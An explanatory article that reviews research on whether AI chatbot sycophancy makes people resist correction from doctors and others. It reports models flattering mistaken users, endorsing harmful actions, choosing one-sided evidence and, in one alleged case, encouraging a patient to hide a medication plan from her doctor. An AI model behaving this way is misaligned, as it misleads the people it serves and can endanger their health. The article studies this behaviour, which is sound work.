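# How AI validation changes whether people accept human correction

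## What it means to accept or discount a correction

People increasingly discuss decisions with an AI chatbot before they discuss them with another person, so a chatbot may already have agreed with them when a doctor, colleague or supervisor tells them they are wrong. Researchers in psychology, economics and human-computer interaction have begun to ask whether that agreement changes how people respond to the correction, and whether any such change makes their decisions worse.

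Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often moves slowly. In August 2024 his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him it was time to start treatment. Decades of unexplained illness had made Riley wary of medicine, and he asked for time to think. He also questioned several AI tools, mainly Perplexity, a search engine that generates answers with citations. At the next appointment he was sure that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the leukaemia turns aggressive, and that the treatment would make it worse. Marzbani saw no sign of it in Riley's laboratory results or scans.

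*He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, reports that in the summer of 2025 Riley's son Ben discovered the Perplexity report and wrote to two researchers whose work it cited. Both replied within hours that Riley should listen to his oncologist, and one could not recognise his own study in the summary. Riley refused the treatment for months more, began it only when his health was failing, and died that December.

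A reluctant patient found support in a chatbot, and three doctors who knew the subject then failed to change his mind. The case is weaker evidence about causes than it looks. Ben Riley writes in his essay *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, that his father believed in the complication because Perplexity told him so. The software may therefore have supplied the diagnosis to a man who already disliked being treated. But Ben also thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that his father would have found some other piece of research to justify refusing. We can't tell from one case how his father would have answered the same doctors without the chatbot.

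### Validation, sycophancy and correction

AI validation here means that a chatbot expresses agreement with or approval of what a person believes, plans or has done, whether or not the person deserves it. It can be appropriate, as when a chatbot tells someone who is right that they are right. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) grade replies to accounts of personal and workplace conflicts from critical, through neutral and affirmative, up to "hyper-sycophantic". People's trust in the AI rose with the level of validation up to a point and then fell.

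Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant. Because it is a tendency, a single reply cannot establish it. In one questionnaire item, Yu and Rau ask people whether the assistant would have agreed with them even if they had clearly been in the wrong. This is the right question, but a user who has seen only one warm reply cannot check the answer. Researchers check by giving models many cases in which the user is mistaken.

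A human correction is a statement by another person, such as an expert, a colleague or an overseer, that one's judgement is wrong or should change. The evidence supported Marzbani, but corrections from doctors and supervisors can also be wrong, and a person who accepts every correction is not reasoning well either.

Current chatbots side with mistaken users often enough for this to matter, though the rate depends heavily on the test. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had a simulated patient press a wrong diagnosis on nine models for three turns without adding any new symptoms. By the end, the models ranked the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was plausible and close to the right one, the average was 32.1%, with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free-tier models of the two most widely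 used chat assistants. One simulated patient, like Riley, claimed a rare condition and a history of dismissal by doctors. The models adopted his belief 43.0% of the time on average (9.3% for Claude Sonnet 5). Real patients use less clinical language than these simulated ones, so the figures may not carry over exactly.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions. On three sets of questions, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 71.7% to 79.9% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. On factual questions, after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, its final answer was correct 59.6% of the time. An instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement raised this to 81.9%, so the rate is partly a design choice.

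A chatbot can also agree with a user less openly, by choosing which arguments to mention. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that favoured the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that this level of sycophancy was typical, with no clear rise over time.

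### Measuring how far people move

Psychologists study the reception of advice with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge", makes a numerical estimate, for instance of the distance between two cities. The participant then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

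Suppose someone first guesses 100, an advisor says 140, and the person settles on 112. The person has moved 12 of a possible 40, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. Staying at 100 would give it a weight of 0, moving halfway to 120 would give 0.5, and adopting 140 would give 1.

People usually favour their own estimate over advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. There were signs of publication bias, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. The usual benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two equally good estimates with unrelated errors halves the expected squared error.

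A person who always moved 39% of the way towards the advice would fall only slightly short of that benchmark, with an expected squared error about 52% of a single estimate's, against 50% at best. But the mean weight would also be 0.39 if 39% of people adopted the advice whole and the other 61% ignored it. The benefit of averaging would then be lost, because everybody would end up with one person's estimate. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies with this problem in mind. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies participants rejected the advice outright more often than they compromised. A fall in the mean weight could therefore mean that everyone moved a little less or that a few more people didn't move at all.

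People can underweight advice even when they know how good the adviser is. The participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* got feedback after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers told them how their performance compared with their adviser's. They still gave their own judgement too much weight, and missed an average of 13% of the possible accuracy gains. Some resistance to correction therefore exists without chatbots. If a study found that chatbot users give a human's advice a weight of 0.35, that would be little evidence of a chatbot effect without a comparison group that had not used one.

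What people believe about an advisor affects how much weight they give the advice. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If a chatbot's agreement made someone think less of the expert who then objects, the weight they give the expert's correction could drop by roughly the differences between these figures.

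The measure has limitations that matter in a case like Riley's. Experimenters usually record a move away from the advice as zero, so a person who becomes more set against it, as Riley did after an angry phone call from his son, gets the same score as one who ignores it. The experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled also used only numerical judgments, and in 111 of the 129 samples people dealt with the advisor through a computer, whereas Riley faced a yes-or-no choice with a doctor he knew and liked.

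### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A claim that chatbot users "resist correction" could mean that they are more confident before being corrected, that they revise their views less afterwards, or that they don't ask anyone who might object. Each of these can happen without the others, and they show up differently in data.

Higher confidence would appear in ratings collected after the chat but before anyone objects. It does not guarantee stubbornness, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident even as their choices moved away from their first leanings.

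When people revise their judgement less in response to the same correction, their weight of advice is lower. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* traces discounting both to confidence in one's first judgement and to a lack of trust in the advice, so an experimenter who wants to know why the weight fell has to measure both.

The weight also depends on when the "first" estimate is recorded. Suppose an encouraging chatbot leads the person who guessed 100 to lower the guess to 90, and the person then hears 140 from the human advisor and settles on 112. Measured from 100, the weight is 0.3. Measured from 90, it is 22/50, or 0.44, so the person seems more open to the human's advice even though the final answer is the same. Only a study that records the estimate both before and after the chat can separate the chatbot's effect on the person's opinion from its effect on how the person receives the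 correction.

A correction can also lose weight simply because the AI's recommendation takes a share of the decision. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who combines her own prior view, a human advisor's recommendation and an AI's recommendation, weighting each by how precise she believes it to be. Let *a* be the perceived precision of the advisor and *p* that of the AI, both relative to her own view. The advisor's share of her decision is *a* / (1 + *a*) without the AI and *a* / (1 + *a* + *p*) with it. If she thinks all three are equally precise, the advisor's share drops from a half to a third. For example, if her own view is 100, the AI recommends 100 and the advisor recommends 140, she settles on about 113, compared with 120 without the AI.

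That calculation doesn't involve stubbornness, but it does assume that the chatbot's errors are unrelated to hers. This assumption fails if the chatbot repeats her own number back to her. A lower weight on the correction therefore describes how she behaved, and it takes a further argument to show that she made a mistake.

Weight of advice can't be computed when people never consult anyone who could object, because they receive no correction. The evidence then has to come from records of whom they consulted and what they disclosed. In October 2026, the parents of an engineer with epilepsy who had died in Seattle that February sued OpenAI. *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (新周刊, a Chinese magazine, 2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged her to hide from her doctor a plan to reduce her medication. If the allegation is true, the doctor had no chance to correct the plan. Riley heard his oncologist's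 objections, but he kept the warnings from his children and refused to sign a waiver that would have let the oncologist speak to them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a milder version. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or used none. The gap between people's inclination to ask an AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This is a small shift in a stated preference, and nobody was corrected in this comparison. The shift came mostly from feeling understood and not from increased certainty, so people can apparently drift away from those who might object without first becoming surer of themselves.

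Avoidance can also hide a drop in how much people revise their beliefs when corrected. If the people whom AI agreement has made most resistant to correction also stop asking for advice, the patients who still see a doctor will seem to respond normally, and a study of consultations alone will find no effect.

### What a direct test would look like

An experiment that went straight at the question would run roughly as follows.

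1. Participants judge a set of cases with known answers and state how confident they are.
2. Chance decides whether a chatbot agrees with them, stays neutral or disagrees, or whether they use no chatbot. The chatbots all supply the same facts, so that any difference comes from the agreement and not from extra information.
3. Participants state their judgement and confidence again.
4. A human expert objects, in the same words for every group. In a random share of cases the expert is wrong.
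5. Participants give a final judgement. The researchers compute the weight of advice from step 3 onwards and let it go below zero.

A further group would choose for themselves whether to hear from the expert at all, which would pick up avoidance.

Studies can easily leave out cases in which the expert is mistaken, but their results are hard to interpret without them. If a chatbot's agreement makes people give less weight to good and bad corrections alike, they keep more of their errors and also more of their correct answers, and the net harm depends on how often the expert is right. If people give less weight mainly to bad corrections, the chatbot has helped. A study whose expert is always right can show only the errors people keep, not the correct answers they would keep when the expert is wrong.

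Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Naveed and Fain randomised how agreeable the AI was and measured opinion and confidence separately, but no human objected afterwards. Liu and Sinchaisri asked 69 people for a forecast, gave them numerical advice from competing sources, and then asked for a final forecast, but did not set out to vary whether the AI agreed with the participants.

The closest design is in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 83 people to prepare for a discussion of a social issue with a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or stayed balanced. Each participant then discussed the issue with another person by text. People who had used the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more than the others did. People who had used the reinforcing chatbot adopted a more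 agreeable tone with their human partner, which is not what we would expect if the chatbot's agreement had made them combative.

The study still leaves the main question open. The extra opinion change came from the opposing chatbot, which doesn't show that an agreeing chatbot makes opinions harder to change. The human partner was there to talk, not to deliver an expert correction, and the topics had no right answers against which to score a revision. With 83 people split across three groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of agreement in either direction.

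## The view that AI agreement hardens people against correction

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers from economics, computer science and other fields about the 30 decisions in their experiment, and 82.3% predicted that talking to an AI would push people further in the direction they already leaned. The hardening view is that a chatbot's agreement also makes people yield less when a doctor, friend or supervisor objects. If their original judgement was wrong, the result is false confirmation, in which the AI's agreement makes the mistake harder to give up.

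Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks that people learn how to live with others through "social friction", the discomfort of real feedback from real people. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. A flattering chatbot removes this discomfort and what people would learn from it, without its users noticing. Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, says in the same article that people subconsciously see a computer as more objective than a human.

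The argument is that a chatbot agrees with its user more than the facts warrant, that the user becomes more certain and takes the agreement for an impartial verdict, and that a human who then objects seems to the user to be arguing against a neutral judge. The early steps have decent experimental support, but the last has hardly any.

### Quarrels in which the chatbot took the user's side

The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They first measured how often 11 models side with the user. One test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The models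 also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, excluding replies that took no clear position.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such replies. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from the forum. The forum's readers had found the poster at fault in all four, though participants did not know this, and GPT-4o had affirmed the poster. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or sided with the readers. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

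In study 3, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. The endorsing version sided with users about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table gives the difference between people whose AI took their side and people whose AI did not, on seven-point scales.

| Study | Setting | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
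|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral style | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| 2b (801 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| 3 (800 people) | Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The differences in points are easier to interpret than the percentages, because a percentage of a rating has no clear meaning on a scale that starts at 1. A full-point change in how right people feel is still large for one short chat about their own lives. The effects are smaller for real disputes than for imagined ones, as one would expect, since people know far more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read.

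Cheng and colleagues looked beyond ratings to the messages people wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, they found that 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a reply that did not take their side, against 50% after a sycophantic one. Part of the reason may be that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, so people who had just read about their own motives had little prompting to consider anyone else's.

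### Why the label made no difference

Study 2b tested an obvious remedy, labeling the advice as AI-written. An AI wrote all the replies, but half the participants believed that a person had written theirs. Those participants trusted the adviser more, rated the same text as better advice and were more willing to seek advice from it again. The label had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either.

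A likely explanation is that people responded to the reasons in the replies. One poster on the forum had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. The excuse that there were no bins is equally good from a chatbot or a neighbour, and a reader who wants an excuse can adopt it without trusting its source. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people's scepticism about AI did not protect them. However, with about 200 people in each combination of label and reply, the study could have missed a modest difference.

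In study 2a, whether the reply was warm or neutral made no significant difference to the two judgements either. In study 2b, sycophancy had stronger effects on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, raising their sense of being in the right and lowering their willingness to make amends. This fits Turner's point about computers, and participants often described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". But the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it. People may see an adviser as objective because they like its verdict, in which case the perception would be a result of successful flattery rather than a cause.

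Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in studies 2a and 3 they were 13% more likely to say they would return. The problem may therefore be worse than a single conversation shows. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

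### Political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on political views rather than private quarrels. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that was instructed to validate their view, was instructed to question it, had no special instructions, or, as a control, talked about owning cats and dogs.

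*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that validation slightly increased people's extremity, by 2.68 percentage points, and their certainty, by 4.04. The chatbot that questioned people lowered their extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effects of flattery and information by having only some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots supply facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to the agreeing one ended up more extreme than people who had talked to the disagreeing one, but there was no difference when the chatbots supplied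 none. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable, while the one-sided choice of facts accounted for the difference in attitudes.

Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This may be the paper's most important result for the hardening view, because people who mistake agreement for neutrality will tend to mistake disagreement for bias. If they judge humans the same way, they will be less inclined to trust a doctor who disagrees with them. But the participants rated only chatbots, not humans who disagreed with them.

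### How well-chosen examples mislead a careful reasoner

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that an AI's agreement can mislead even a perfectly logical reasoner if she makes one false assumption about where her evidence comes from.

Their reasoner follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. She has seen some initial data, *d*₀, and holds each possible hypothesis *h* with some probability. When a new piece of data *d*₁ arrives, she multiplies her belief in each hypothesis by the probability of seeing that data if the hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

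p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ p(*d*₁ | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₀)

She picks a hypothesis, *h*\*, with probability proportional to how strongly she believes it, and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores what she said and draws its examples from the world as it is. As the examples accumulate, her belief settles on whichever hypothesis best predicts them, which is the true one if it is among her hypotheses.

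A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples from the world as it would be if *h*\* were true. She doesn't know this and updates as before. Batista and Griffiths prove that her expected belief, averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked and the examples she might receive, stays exactly where it was:

average of p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = p(*h* | *d*₀)

The examples arrive with exactly the frequencies that a reasoner's own beliefs led her to expect, so on average she can't learn anything from them. Each reasoner still drifts towards the hypothesis she happened to mention.

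Suppose, for example, that people wonder whether a drug usually helps or usually fails. If it helps, 80% of patients' reports are favourable, and if it fails, 20% are. Everyone starts out thinking the two are equally likely, so half tell the chatbot that the drug probably helps and half that it probably fails. The chatbot then shows each person one real report, chosen to support their guess.

Someone who guessed "helps" has a 0.8 probability of seeing a favourable report, which raises her confidence that the drug helps to 80%, and a 0.2 probability of seeing an unfavourable one, which lowers it to 20%. Her average confidence afterwards is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The same calculation gives 32% for someone who guessed "fails". The average over everyone is still 50%, whatever the drug does, but each group has moved 18 points towards its own guess.

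The drift becomes extreme with more reports. Each favourable report multiplies the hopeful person's odds by four, and each unfavourable one divides them by four. After eight favourable reports and two unfavourable ones, her odds that the drug helps are 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1.

Batista and Griffiths discuss only false certainty, but the same rule also provides the strongest argument for the hardening view. Suppose a doctor now shows her evidence that would have moved her from even odds to 100 to 1 against the drug. She would have accepted this correction if she hadn't used the chatbot. Having used it, she still puts the odds at about 40 to 1 in the drug's favor, even though she isn't being stubborn or vain and every report she read was genuine.

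Her mistake was to treat the reports as a fair sample. If the doctor persuades her that the chatbot picked them to fit her guess, she has no basis for the 4,000 to 1 odds and should return to her starting estimate. The doctor could therefore succeed by arguing about how the chatbot chose its examples, even if arguing about the drug fails. The next section sets out the opposing view, which covers how much weight a reasoner who already suspects this kind of selection should give a chatbot's agreement.

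United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which the hypothesis itself grows. A user offers a hunch, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the AI also affirms. This model also assumes that the user is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and even then she can spiral into delusion.

### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis on 557 people with a variant of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them with help from GPT-5.1. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received a new set of three numbers from the AI. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. A guess such as "even numbers that increase by 2" counted as wrong because it was too narrow.

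Participants were randomly assigned to five groups that differed in how the AI chose its examples. In the first, the AI gave numbers that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8, 10, 12. In the second, it gave numbers that fitted the rule but not the guess, such as 2, 8, 14. The third group got random sets of even numbers. The fourth got GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which numbers to choose, and the fifth got an AI instructed to be enthusiastic and make the participant feel intelligent.

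Participants found the rule most often when given random examples (29.5%). Only 5.9% found it with ordinary GPT-5.1, which was no better than the 8.4% among people whose AI deliberately confirmed their guesses. The enthusiastic AI did somewhat better than both, at 11.8%, so here too the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise. With the AI that disconfirmed people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly better than with the confirming AI.

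Confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and by 5.4 with ordinary GPT-5.1. It fell by 20.6 points when the AI contradicted people's guesses and by 56.8 with random numbers. More people dropped out before the last rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%), but too few to explain the difference in confidence between the two groups.

The experiment supports the most important part of the analysis, because an ordinary chatbot that had not been told to flatter left people more confident in a wrong answer without giving them a single false example. The puzzle was abstract and people had nothing at stake, so the result may not transfer to beliefs they have held for years. It may also depend on the kind of mistake people make. When a guess is too narrow, such as "even numbers that increase by 2", every example that fits the guess also fits the true rule,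 so confirming examples cannot expose the error.

### Nobody objected after the chat

These experiments all measured what people think when the conversation with the AI ends. None tested how people respond when a human then tells them they are wrong, which is what the hardening view is about. The number game could easily have included such a test, with a person pointing out after three confirming rounds that 2, 8, 14 also fits the rule. Participants whose AI gave them counterexamples lost a good deal of confidence, so people clearly do respond to counterexamples in this game. Whether they respond less after a run of agreement is unknown.

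Feeling in the right is an imperfect measure of resistance to correction. Someone who is sure of her case may drop it at once when a person she respects contradicts her, while someone who feels only mildly in the right may refuse to change her mind out of pride. Apologising is also a poor measure of accepting correction, since people apologise to keep the peace while privately convinced that they did nothing wrong.

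Study 2b comes close to testing this view directly. Some participants read a judgement that they were in the wrong and believed it came from another person. It affected them about as much as the same words from an AI. The study also included AI agreement, but no participant received AI agreement and human correction one after the other.

Study 3 is relevant for a different reason. The participants' conflicts were real, and in many of them the other person had presumably already complained. If so, the chatbot agreed with participants after a human had objected, and its agreement made them give that objection less weight. The view predicts a similar effect, but with the agreement coming before the objection. Cheng and colleagues did not report who had complained of what, so this reading of Study 3 is a guess. Song and colleagues found an agreeable tone among users of their reinforcing chatbot,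 which is, if anything, evidence against the view.

### What the comparison groups heard

The size of the effects depends heavily on what the comparison group heard. In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, that group's AI disapproved of the user. Scientific American describes the AI's disapproval in the imagined disputes as critical but polite. The differences in the table therefore combine any effect of agreement on one group with any effect of criticism on the other.

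The published figures for study 3 imply that people rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after the endorsing chatbot and about 4.2 after the disapproving one. If they would have rated themselves 4.7 without a chatbot, agreement and criticism each account for half of the gap. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, criticism accounts for all of it. The experiment had no comparison group to show which is true.

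Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline. They had found that people often read a neutral reply as implicitly taking their side, so a comparison with a neutral chatbot could hide part of the effect of agreement. That is a fair reason to leave out a neutral chatbot, but it doesn't justify leaving out a group that uses no chatbot at all.

Rathje and colleagues included a control group, in which people chatted about cats and dogs. The validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points relative to that group, but the gap between it and the chatbot that questioned people was about 5 points. Without the control group, they would have reported an effect nearly twice as large.

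The other studies with a milder comparison mostly point the same way:

- Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss stronger content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. The AI's style made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. The AI with instructions to put accuracy first was more likely than the ordinary model to leave people less confident. With about 50 people for each style, the study could easily have missed a small effect.
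- In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a sycophantic AI did not leave people significantly more certain than a neutral one, and in an additional study of 1,099 people it did not make them blame the other party more.
- Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. The chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, the reverse of what most of the experts had predicted. A version with instructions to be more sycophantic brought them less close together, but still did not drive them significantly further apart than no chatbot did.

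Conlon and Schwardmann's second result, that more sycophancy pushed people towards their first leanings, supports the hardening view. But an ordinary chatbot also brings up considerations that its user had missed, and in their experiment these outweighed the flattery. They object to Cheng and colleagues' study because it doesn't identify the effect of using an AI compared with deciding without one.

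The number game results are similarly lopsided. Agreement raised confidence by 5 to 10 points, while contrary examples lowered it by 21 to 57. The experiments are better evidence that criticism softens people than that agreement hardens them. This matters for chatbot design, because a company that replaces a candid model with an agreeable one removes the softening effect. But the hardening view is correct only if agreement leaves people more resistant to correction than they would have been without the chat, and on that comparison the effects so far are small, absent or reversed.

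The experiments on quarrels, politics and the number game also used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This matters less for the first two, where the researchers set the chatbot's agreement themselves, so the results show how people react to agreement from any model. But ordinary GPT-5.1's poor result in the number game depends on how that model happened to choose its examples. A model that offered counterexamples unasked would probably have left its users less sure and more often right.

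## The view that giving a correction less weight can be reasonable

Suppose one specialist supports a patient's view and another objects to it. She should be harder to persuade than a patient who has heard only the objection. The same reasoning applies if the support came from a chatbot, provided the chatbot is competent and agrees more readily with people who are right than with people who are wrong. The doctor who objects may be mistaken, and the chatbot may have noticed something the doctor missed. On this view, good reasoning can require responding less to a correction. Psychologists have a similar dispute about pairs of people who reject outside advice.

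### When the AI is right and the doctor is wrong

Experts make mistakes. It is less obvious whether current AI could catch them, but medical researchers published a good deal of evidence on this in 2026.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of the patient's visit, working from the written record. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had produced them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

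| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in 51 cases and Physician 1 in 42, so the AI must have been right in at least nine cases that Physician 1 got wrong. For Physician 2, the number is at least 13. Someone who always dropped the AI's diagnosis when the doctor disagreed would have lost all those correct answers.

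The physicians also caught cases that the AI missed. If o1 and Physician 1 missed cases independently of each other, o1 would have been right in about 62% of the triage cases where only one of them was right, and in about 54% at admission. Its share would be higher if they tended to miss the same cases. These figures support taking the AI's opinion seriously when a doctor objects, but they give little reason to ignore the doctor.

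Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, and that nobody made decisions in real time or managed a patient. This limitation matters less here than usual, since a second opinion is what the patient wants from the chatbot. A more important limitation is that o1 saw only text, while a doctor can also see how ill someone looks. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models.

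The gap between AI and physicians is wider in Microsoft's results. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask the patient, order tests and revise their hypotheses as results come in. It solved 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. Generalist physicians solved 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, according to 박 (2026) in the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. For emergency admissions, the same report gives figures of 80% for the AI and 47% for physicians. The main caveat, reported in Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), is that the test was a simulation and the doctors were not specialists working together. Riley's correction came from an oncologist who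 was treating him for the disease in question, so the 36% figure is weak evidence of how far he should have trusted that correction.

Models do less well at some of what a conversation with a patient requires, including weighing alternative diagnoses, which is what a patient with a mistaken theory about her illness most needs. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request clinical information one item at a time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. On average, the models scored 66.6% for the diagnosis and 43.6% for weighing the alternatives, which was the weakest component for every model. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in 21 models on 29 standardised cases.

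A model can also be excellent at diagnosing from the record alone and still be a poor judge of someone else's diagnosis. No patient in these comparisons pressed her own theory on the AI. When simulated patients did so in the experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues, the models ended up ranking the wrong diagnosis first in almost a quarter of conversations.

### How much the objection should move her

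A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence, such as a confirmation, supports a belief. It is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. Multiplying the belief's prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

In an invented case, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a new drug is causing her headaches. Her doctor objects. If the doctor objects to 20% of patients who are right about such things and 80% of those who are wrong, the objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.80, or 1/4. Her odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4, which lowers her belief to 20%.

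Now suppose she asked a chatbot before the appointment, and it agreed with her. It agrees with 90% of people who are right and 51% of people who are wrong, so its agreement multiplies her odds of being right by 0.90/0.51, or about 1.8. That raises her confidence from 50% to about 64%. The doctor's objection then divides her odds by four, which lowers her confidence to about 31%. She has made no mistake in her reasoning, yet she is 11 points more confident than she would have been without the chatbot.

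But she may trust the chatbot too much. If she believes that it agrees with only 20% of people who are wrong, she will use a ratio of 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. The chatbot's agreement then raises her confidence to 82%, and the doctor's objection lowers it to 53%, when it should be 31%. This error could easily change what she does, because she might keep taking the drug at 31% but stop at 53%.

The 51% rate is made up, although it matches the share of quarrels in which the models tested by Cheng and colleagues affirmed a poster whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Other tests give quite different rates. Batista and Griffiths cite 2025 measurements by Wang and colleagues, in which a simple statement of opinion led seven families of models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The next table varies only this rate in the example.

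| How often the AI agrees with people who are wrong | Where the rate comes from | Likelihood ratio of its agreement | Belief after the AI agrees | Belief after the doctor objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | Claude Sonnet 5, plausible wrong diagnoses | 8.4 | 89% | 68% |
| 20% | The woman's mistaken assumption | 4.5 | 82% | 53% |
| 32.1% | Average of nine models, plausible wrong diagnoses | 2.8 | 74% | 41% |
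| 51% | The invented example | 1.8 | 64% | 31% |
| 63.7% | Average of seven model families in 2025 | 1.4 | 59% | 26% |
| 90% | An AI that agrees with everyone equally | 1.0 | 50% | 20% |

These rows are only rough guides to real chatbots. The two rates for wrong diagnoses come from simulated patients in a study by Manoranjan and colleagues. The 90% rate for people who are right is an assumption in every row, and a model that agrees with nearly everybody who is wrong would probably agree with more than 90% of people who are right.

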